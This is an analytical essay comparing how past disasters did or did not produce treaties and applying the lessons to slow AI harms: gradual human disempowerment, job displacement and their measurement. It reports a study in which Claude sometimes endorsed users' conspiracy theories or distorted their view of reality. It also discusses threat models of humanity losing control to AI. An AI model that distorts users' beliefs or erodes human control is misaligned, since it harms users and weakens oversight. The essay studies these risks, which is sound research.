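The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed perhaps 200,000 people by the end of that year. Nobody doubted what had killed them or who was responsible. In June 1946 the US representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect every country and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after China had become the fifth nuclear power. It obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them but commits the five nuclear powers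 to little more than negotiating in good faith about disarmament.

Hiroshima is the strongest evidence that a terrible event is not enough to produce agreement. The bombing killed many people, its cause was known, and a detailed proposal to control nuclear weapons was ready within a year. But the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and each would have taken a serious military risk by going first.

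The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was much smaller. A valve stuck open, misleading instrument readings confused the operators, and part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. The dose at the edge of the site was about 1 millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. The United States reformed its regulator and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body, but no treaty followed. Operators in Ohio and Switzerland had earlier recovered from the same fault. The US regulator had received a report of the Ohio incident, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

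The Three Mile Island accident encouraged governments to exchange incident reports across borders. They also returned to emergency assistance, on which they had failed to agree a treaty in the 1960s. NEA and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that they still expected a binding agreement to take too long, so they asked for advisory guidelines first. Negotiators relied on these guidelines when they drafted the conventions that followed Chernobyl in 1986. Three Mile Island produced no binding rule, but without it those conventions would probably have taken longer.

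The Convention on Nuclear Safety was already in force when the Fukushima disaster happened. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down, and more than 160,000 people fled. IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan that September. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require states to design new plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of the surrounding land. The same objective would have applied to existing plants, some of which would have needed costly refits.

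Russia and the United States opposed the amendment, diplomats told Reuters. Opponents argued that it would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* gave their reason as "a matter of national sovereignty". Adoption required a two-thirds majority, according to the same report, but the parties chose to proceed by consensus, which gave any objector a veto. They could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the conference. The Declaration repeats much of the Swiss text as principles to guide states "as appropriate", and calls only for reasonably practicable improvements to existing plants.

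The head of the Swiss regulator called the result a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He had some grounds, because many countries had already tested their reactors against extreme events and added safety equipment, though no treaty required it. But because countries failed to agree on a binding rule, a government that later neglects the principles will have broken a political commitment but no law.

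COVID-19 led to a treaty, though slowly. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Its members agreed to negotiate in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States. Sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and the WHO has no power to enforce it. The members postponed an annex on how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them.

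The dispute over the virus's origin made agreement harder by worsening relations between China and the United States, but it was probably not the main reason for the delay. Rich and poor countries argued for years over access to vaccines and technology, and would have done so even if the origin had been certain. The earlier SARS outbreak killed fewer than 800 people in 2002 and 2003, yet WHO members adopted a binding revision of the International Health Regulations in 2005. They had ordered that revision in 1995, so the outbreak gave new urgency to work already under way.

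### Rules that came before any disaster

Governments have also banned weapons that had not yet caused a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. A US nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 had given some warning of the danger by disabling several satellites, but nobody had used a weapon from orbit. Neither superpower gave up much, because ground-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate.

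The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. From 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross gathered military, medical and legal experts to describe what such weapons would do to soldiers. This allowed campaigners to present a specific, easily imagined injury before armies had used the weapons on any scale. The United States and China had developed some of them but did not depend on them. The protocol still allows armies to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even if these occasionally blind someone.

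A ban agreed before any disaster can also be weak. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, after the United States renounced its own programme, but gave it no system of inspection. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme after signing. States may find it easy to renounce a weapon they consider unimportant, and then to cheat if they change their minds and nobody is checking.

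### Rules for continuing harm

Landmines, tobacco and ozone-depleting chemicals did most of their damage continuously, with no clear start or end and no single incident to report. In the early 1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Each explosion was sudden and had an identifiable victim, but the explosions were scattered across dozens of countries and continued long after the wars had ended. A coalition of charities began a campaign for a ban in 1992, using photographs and survivors' testimony to make the individual injuries visible.

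Governments first discussed landmines under an existing weapons convention that worked by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a full ban outside that forum. Fourteen months later, in December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. China, Russia and the United States did not join. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. Willing states can negotiate a strict treaty quickly, but it does not bind states that refuse to join, and members may leave when they feel threatened.

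Tobacco kills far more people than landmines do, but the treaty on it took much longer to produce. Large studies in Britain and the United States connected smoking with lung cancer in 1950. The industry disputed the evidence and lobbied against regulation for decades before WHO members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. Scientific uncertainty explains little of this delay. If smokers are twenty times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, smoking accounts for 95 per cent of smokers' cases (1 − 1/20). Almost any court would accept that figure as sufficient evidence of causation, and the manufacturer's name is on the packet. The convention requires its parties to restrict advertising and mandate printed health warnings, but it does not limit how much tobacco anyone may sell.

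In all three cases the harm came from a physical product that governments could define and whose makers were known. No one had to prove which cigarette had caused a tumour, or which refrigerator had released a particular molecule. Governments can therefore make a rule against a slow harm without waiting for an incident, but these precedents are less useful where people cannot agree on what the harmful product or activity is.

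### How much did the ozone hole matter?

The ozone case could belong in either group. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which led several countries to restrict CFCs in spray cans. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on the problem but set no limits. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, and in September 1987 negotiators completed the Montreal Protocol. From this timeline, the discovery of the hole looks like a focusing event that turned a commitment to cooperate into binding limits.

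Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic ozone hole had not influenced the Montreal Protocol talks, because nobody yet knew what caused it and the models that negotiators used had not predicted it. Scientists published convincing evidence that CFCs were responsible only after the Protocol was complete. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that a discovery could change what people thought reasonable even if they kept it out of the formal discussion. In her account, the hole made it easier to argue for precaution while the science remained unsettled.

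A third explanation requires no shock. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official US estimates that the Protocol's benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancers, would be more than a hundred times its cost. The United States would have gained from such a deal even if no one had found the ozone hole. DuPont, the leading American manufacturer, also had reason to expect a good market for substitutes, although they were not yet in full production.

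The ozone hole probably contributed more to the tightening of the rules than to the decision to negotiate, which governments made before they knew about the hole. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990, after scientists had established that these chemicals caused the hole, governments agreed to eliminate them. None of the three accounts can be tested, because we cannot observe what would have happened without the discovery, and the Protocol is weak evidence that a shock is either necessary or sufficient for a treaty.

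### Five proposed conditions

Analysts of AI governance have proposed five conditions that make a disaster more likely to lead to an international agreement. The first is an existing, trusted institution with the expertise to convene states and draft a text. The second is a clear cause of the harm. The third is harm that crosses borders, which gives several governments a direct interest in preventing another disaster. The fourth is political incentives that favour cooperation, and the fifth is a workable solution that is ready to use.

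Chernobyl met all five conditions. The IAEA had members on both sides of the Cold War. Radioactive material in Scandinavia could be traced to a Soviet reactor. The 1984 and 1985 guidelines supplied much of the draft text. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had promised greater openness and wanted to repair his country's reputation, while Western governments wanted to reassure people who had become afraid of nuclear power.

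Fukushima met three of these conditions. The IAEA had gained experience and a safety convention since 1986, the causes of the meltdowns were known, and Switzerland had drafted an amendment. But winds carried most of the fallout over the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct damage, and two of the largest nuclear powers opposed the change. The conditions therefore seem to explain the difference between the cases. However, the cases are not fully comparable, because under the 1986 conventions states had to report accidents, whereas under the Swiss amendment they would have had to alter power stations. Chernobyl did not quickly lead to a binding rule requiring such alterations either.

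The conditions fit the other cases less well:

- The existing institution was an obstacle to a landmine ban, since any member could block consensus there. Campaigners succeeded by leaving it.
- Mines and cigarettes mostly injure people within the country that uses them, so harm across borders is not necessary.
- The Outer Space Treaty and the laser protocol had no casualties whose cause anyone needed to establish.
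- After Hiroshima the cause was certain and a solution was on the table, but political alignment was missing and no agreement followed.

Political alignment is the only condition present in every successful case, but this is nearly circular, because observers usually infer that governments were ready to agree from the fact that they agreed. The condition would be more useful if someone could measure it beforehand, perhaps from the burden each major power expected to bear or from its previous votes.

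The conditions also overlap. A clear cause helps suggest a solution, and a cheap solution makes political support easier to win. The proposal rests on only four cases (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone depletion and COVID-19), chosen because they were well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so four cases are too few to show which conditions matter. The proponents acknowledge that their list is a rough guide and cannot predict what will happen.

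Adding familiar cases would not solve the problem, because the choice of cases can favour either conclusion. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and governments signed the first convention on safety at sea in January 1914. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents nine years later, but most countries have never ratified it. A proper test would count how many of all disasters above some size led to a binding rule. The study of 85 countries by Nohrstedt and colleagues came closer to this. It found no link between the severity of disasters and preparedness at home, but it did not measure treaties.

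### What comparative research adds

*Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), is the fullest comparison of shocks and regulation. It examines how the United States, European countries and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised their agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, notes that the book deliberately covers crises that were typically followed by some regulation. Its evidence can therefore show how rules change after a crisis, but not how often a crisis leads to new rules. The chapter mentions US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of shocks that led to little new regulation, and gives the American programme against acid rain, adopted in 1990, as an example of a major rule without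 a preceding crisis.

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), a conference paper, lists what separates significant reform from the cosmetic kind. The list resembles the five conditions in some respects. Officials should already have invested in a reform that opponents had blocked, which is a stronger requirement than having a solution available. American drug law illustrates the difference. By mid-1962, a committee had greatly weakened Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate the drug industry. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed a strengthened bill that October, although regulators had kept thalidomide off the American market and few American families had suffered.

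The thalidomide case also fits Balleisen's idea of proximity. People respond to a crisis when they think something similar could happen to them, and using the same technology can matter as much as living nearby. This may explain why Chernobyl did not discredit all reactors equally, since Western operators could say that theirs had a different design. Balleisen's other factors include how severe the harm is, whether there are villains and victims, and whether events repeat, which increases the pressure and lets officials refine their proposals. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were such a sequence. Balleisen notes that even successful reform often takes a decade or more, because investigators need time to establish causes and regulators need time to write and apply rules.

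These findings come mostly from national regulation, where a government can impose rules on reluctant companies, but no authority can do the same to states. In his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary measures against threats to all of humanity. He examined the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014, according to the abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

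Sears concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. Leaders can describe a technology as a danger to humanity, which favours common limits, or as something a rival might obtain first, which favours a race. He expected the second description to prevail when the balance of power is unstable, when influential groups at home benefit from competition, or when leaders fear the rival more than the technology. His account explains the failure of the Baruch Plan better than any shortage of evidence does. It also suggests that a disaster could lead to either common limits or a race, since a government that blamed a rival for an attack might respond by building more of the technology.

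*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds that every attempt to have states treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has so far failed. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced particular nuclear dangers without removing the overall threat. Whether they count as successes depends on whether the aim is to make a technology safer or to end the threat it poses.

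*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that when scientists built the first atomic bombs, leaders did not agree that the weapons endangered humanity. By the time this was widely accepted, armies and alliances depended on them. Nuclear weapons also seemed to make large wars less frequent, though a war would be far worse if deterrence ever failed. Each generation could benefit and leave most of the risk to later ones, so even a frightening near miss did not give governments enough reason to abandon the weapons.

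Florian Rabitz, who studies international cooperation on technology, reaches a similar view for different reasons. Rabitz argues that states struggle to agree on rules for a new technology because its effects are uncertain and only some states can develop it. These problems ease as the technology matures, but by then industries and governments have invested in it and resist strict rules. On this account, orbital nuclear weapons and blinding lasers were unusually easy to ban because the harm was foreseeable before any major state relied on them.

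## Would a gradual loss of human influence be noticed in time to act?

Gradual disempowerment would begin with governments, companies and individuals handing work to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply. They would come to depend on AI, which would make it hard to restrict, and people would lose influence over the results. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way even if no AI system rebelled and each one did what its owner asked.

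### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and striking. They put more weight on the less visible fact that these institutions cannot function without people. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies mostly make things for people who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that spread it.

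AI could remove this need. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people could move into others, but AI might compete for nearly all mental work. A company that has a person check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that does not. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to software. Once companies and students expect AI to master a skill, they have less reason to invest in teaching or learning it, which makes AI more likely to replace people in that work.

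Institutions that needed people less would have less reason to serve them. People might still grow richer through shares or state payments while losing their say over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities. AI systems would also produce and recommend most of what people read and watched, and an idea could spread without benefiting any human community. Politicians would still have to win elections, but they would rely on AI to draft and even explain the law. A government with automated police would have less reason to fear that officers might refuse an order.

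Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did, and so bring about laws and attitudes that favour further replacement. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is social media's effect on elections and trust, which it treats as settled although researchers still dispute it. Kulveit and colleagues do not say which area would lose human influence first, so it is unclear where to look for early signs.

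The argument depends on the assumptions that AI will replace most human work rather than assist with it, and that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. The second assumption can be checked against some historical evidence.

### A government that no longer needs wages

Public revenue is the easiest example to work through. Taxes take about a third of what an employer spends on a worker, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), but a much smaller share of the profit from replacing that worker. Suppose a country has ten million workers, each costing an employer $60,000 a year, of which the government receives $20,000. Companies then replace some workers with AI agents that cost $20,000 per job and keep the other $40,000 as profit.

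| Stage | Revenue from wages | Revenue from AI profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the jobs | $200 billion | $0 | $200 billion |
| AI does half; 15 per cent tax on the profits | $100 billion | $30 billion | $130 billion |
| AI does half; 50 per cent tax on the profits | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| AI does all; 50 per cent tax on the profits | $0 | $200 billion | $200 billion |

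These invented figures leave out sales taxes and any tax on the firms that supply the AI, which may be abroad. In the second row, the government is $70 billion short just as five million people need support. Raising the tax on profits is a sensible response that restores the budget, and most voters would probably welcome it.

The first and last rows have the same total, but the government's situation has changed. At the start, ten million workers could cause a fiscal crisis by refusing to work. By the end, only the companies could cause one, and citizens would depend on the government for their income. *Position* (2026) urges legislatures to tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would close the gap in the second row, but it would also help the country reach the last row.

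Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists associate with oil and minerals, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains. The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, since they do little paid work but political parties court them because they vote.

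None of these cases is a full test, because Norway still taxes its workers heavily and pensioners vote in countries that need other people's labour. But the cases do suggest that strong institutions can outlast some of the state's dependence on its people that helped create them, and that a country's institutions before automation may matter as much as its revenue afterwards.

### How far does the climate comparison hold?

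A gradual loss of human influence resembles climate change mainly in how the harm would come about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as the accumulation of local, often rational decisions to delegate. Humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals, so nobody would have made the decision to give up control, and nobody could reverse it. The free-rider problem also applies, to companies as well as countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

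A gradual loss of human influence may happen much faster than climate change. Kulveit and colleagues set no timetable, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and many researchers would put the risk far lower or later. If he were right about the dates, the fifteen years that passed between the first warning about ozone depletion and a binding rule would be too long.

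Disempowerment would also damage the institutions that have to respond to it. Warming has so far done little to prevent governments from negotiating or courts from hearing cases, but disempowerment would make both harder. A longer delay in noticing it (D) would therefore also lengthen the time needed to respond (R). Suppose the loss became irreversible after 15 years (W), and governments needed six years to respond if they noticed at once, plus six months for each year of delay. Then R = 6 + D/2, and the condition D + R < W becomes 1.5D < 9, so they would have to notice within six years. If the delay did not slow their response, they would have nine years to notice.

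*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from having no realistic means of regaining it. Only the second would make the loss irreversible. A tax office that had automated its decisions a year ago could probably rehire the people who used to make them, but after twenty years it might find nobody who knew how to do the work.

Ordinary economic statistics might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages can rise at first because automating some tasks makes people's work on the remaining essential tasks more valuable. A government watching wages and GDP could therefore conclude that nothing was wrong until quite late. With climate change, by contrast, thermometers showed warming while most of the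 damage was still to come.

Kulveit argued in a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, that AI companies have little institutional interest in examining the problem closely. He wrote that their founders worried more about technical failures and power than about the wider economy. One of those companies has since published the largest study of a related problem, with two of his co-authors among its researchers.

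### What do the first measurements show?

The company is Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that might leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

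Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than when they wrote software (under 1 per cent). The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

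To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in who gave feedback, or in how much people were willing to confide.

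Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. But approval fell well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret. People apparently noticed a message they regretted sending more readily than a mistaken belief. If that is true of AI advice in general, user complaints will be a poor warning of the slower kinds of harm.

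All these figures describe individual users rather than society. Someone could lose their job and all political influence while having only harmless conversations with a chatbot, and a chatbot could give someone bad advice about a boyfriend without affecting who governs. The study does not count a lost skill as disempowerment unless the person needed it to understand the world or act on their values. It also does not measure whether the world responds to what people want, which is the main concern of Kulveit and colleagues.

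*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) comes closest to an institutional measure of the loss of human influence. Atkinson and O'Bryan ran 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The average share of text it flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to about 5 per cent for the American sources and 7 per cent for the Chinese ones by early 2026, though only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing. China's internet regulator had the highest share, at 13 per cent. The White House science office and AI-related entries in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI writing.

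Pangram's maker helped fund the study, and independent tests of the program on Chinese text are scarce. A more basic problem is that knowing who drafted a text does not show who made the decision. An official may make a decision and have AI write it up, or may personally write up a decision that AI recommended. The method is still useful because outsiders can repeat it every month, while the official US inventory of AI uses exempts defence and intelligence agencies.

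Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Governments do not yet collect such figures routinely. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions already serve people well enough for corrections to work. If that is wrong, measuring decline from today's level would understate the problem.

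Better statistics could partly replace a dramatic event as a prompt to act. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the incident-reporting rules in California and the EU are designed for separate events and miss ongoing conditions, which have no clear beginning or end. They suggest copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. A government could set a similar limit on, for example, the share of benefit claims that AI refuses without an official looking at them.

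### Would people fight back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that society would drift into disempowerment so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, mobilisation and backlash. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

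He also argues that fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, warning about disempowerment might help prevent it.

It is slightly unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues consider only harmful feedback. They discuss whether states, markets and culture could keep each other in check, and conclude that each would come under similar pressure. They also argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could stop a revolt before it spread. But they say little about the earlier years, when resistance would have its best chance because the police would still be human and most employers would still need staff.

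The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance depends on leverage that AI would remove. The Luddites had little leverage. The British government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept spreading. Later workers won higher pay and the vote partly because factories and armies needed them. The Hollywood writers won contract limits on AI while the studios still needed writers. A strike by people whose work AI can already do would cost their employers much less.

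Protest may also draw attention to the wrong part of the problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush relief to visibly collapsing industries while people's wider role in the economy keeps shrinking. The scenario is speculative, but governments have often responded to floods in much the same way.

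Jedlička concedes much of this, including that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He argues that a smooth decline is unlikely, which could be true even if people resisted and lost.

Climate history supports Jedlička in part. Millions of people joined the school climate strikes of 2019, and some governments adopted binding limits. But people also mobilised against the remedies. In France, the government cancelled a fuel tax rise in December 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests. Global emissions have still not clearly begun to fall. Jedlička himself observes that some risks, such as those of fossil fuels, become clear only after a technology is deeply entrenched. The climate record suggests that people would respond to a slow AI harm, but it gives little reason to expect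 them to respond in time.

AI could provoke a stronger response than climate change has, since it would harm voters alive today, many of whom might lose their jobs. But climate campaigners have been able to work through courts and elections that warming has barely damaged. Opponents of AI would have the same advantage only if they acted before AI weakened those institutions.

### Diffuse, slow and hard to trace

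Gradual disempowerment rates high on diffuseness because almost everyone would lose some influence, though the first people replaced would lose more and the owners of AI companies might gain. The delay would probably be fewer years than for climate change, but long compared with the time available to respond. This is the least certain of the three ratings, because nobody has yet measured the loss across a whole society.

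A gradual loss of human influence would be hard to attribute. Citizens can lose influence for other reasons, such as the power of wealthy donors, so even the link to AI in general would be less certain than the link between emissions and warming. A company may know which program replaced its accounts department, but closing one department does not disempower a society, and no single company would be responsible for the overall loss.

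The loss itself would therefore not be a focusing event, but one of its symptoms might be. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case had identifiable victims and an authority to blame, but the accusations had gone on for years before the public learned of their scale.

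A future government might have to shut down a faulty AI system that ran its tax collection or pensions, and discover that it no longer had staff who could do the work. Officials and the public would learn this at about the same time, but the easiest fix would be a backup AI system, which would leave the country just as dependent on AI. A general strike that failed because AI kept everything running would show the loss of influence more clearly, but by then the strikers would have little power left to change the rules.

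## Would workers and voters trace lost jobs to AI?

Losing a job is much easier to notice than losing a little political influence. The person affected knows at once, and statistical offices count the unemployed every month. It is harder to establish why work is scarce, and in late 2026 economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced employment for any large group of workers. Job displacement may therefore not be the slow AI harm most likely to provoke a response in time, despite its visibility.

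### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks.

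They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in other occupations offset most of the decline.

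Several details suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened since July 2025, when it was 15 per cent. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have the chatbot Claude do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors nevertheless do not claim that AI caused the gap. In one version of their analysis, employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 points after they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people acquire through formal education. The ADP sample is also unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points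 in the ADP payroll data. In a large government survey it was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Unemployment among US college graduates under 29 rose only slightly, from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. This can still be consistent with the payroll study's findings, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed.

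### AI or remote work?

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists may therefore have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners they seldom meet, so remote work makes experienced applicants more attractive.

Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The share of new hires going to early-career workers had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026). When Lambert and Schindler tested AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain the decline. Occupations highly exposed to either had reduced their junior share by around five percentage points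 more than occupations with low exposure. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

A joint test like this relies on occupations where exposure to remote work and exposure to AI differ. Lawyers can often work from home but are relatively little exposed to AI, while receptionists are more exposed to AI but have to be at the front desk. Junior hiring fell more in jobs like law, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter forklightning. The newsletter adds that the junior share was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. Few employers could have replaced anyone with AI by then. Even in September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in Employ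 America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*.

Other research also favours remote work as the explanation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that it explains 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in remote-work occupations but no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute reports in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. But remote work doesn't easily explain that rise either, since people without degrees are less likely to have jobs they could do from home.

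Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the ADP records as closely as they could, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. They also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations that must be done in person, such as bank teller. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and judged seniority mainly by role, while the ADP records include workers' ages.

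Remote work better explains the start of the decline, because it came first. AI more plausibly explains why the gap kept widening into 2026, well after the shift to remote work had levelled off. Lambert and Schindler do not rule this out, since their data end in 2025. Nobody yet knows how much each contributed. The answer affects what governments should do, because better management could solve much of a problem caused by remote work but would do little for beginners whose tasks AI had taken over.

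### Jobs that nobody offered

In the ADP records, the gap for young workers comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones.

Suppose an accounting firm normally recruits ten graduates a year, but this year recruits eight because its staff now use AI to check invoices. It dismisses nobody, so it has nothing to announce. Three hundred people apply, and 292 receive the same rejection letter, two more than usual. Two applicants have lost a job to AI, but neither the applicants nor the firm could say which two. The firm's managers may not even think of AI as the reason if they left the two posts unfilled because the team was coping.

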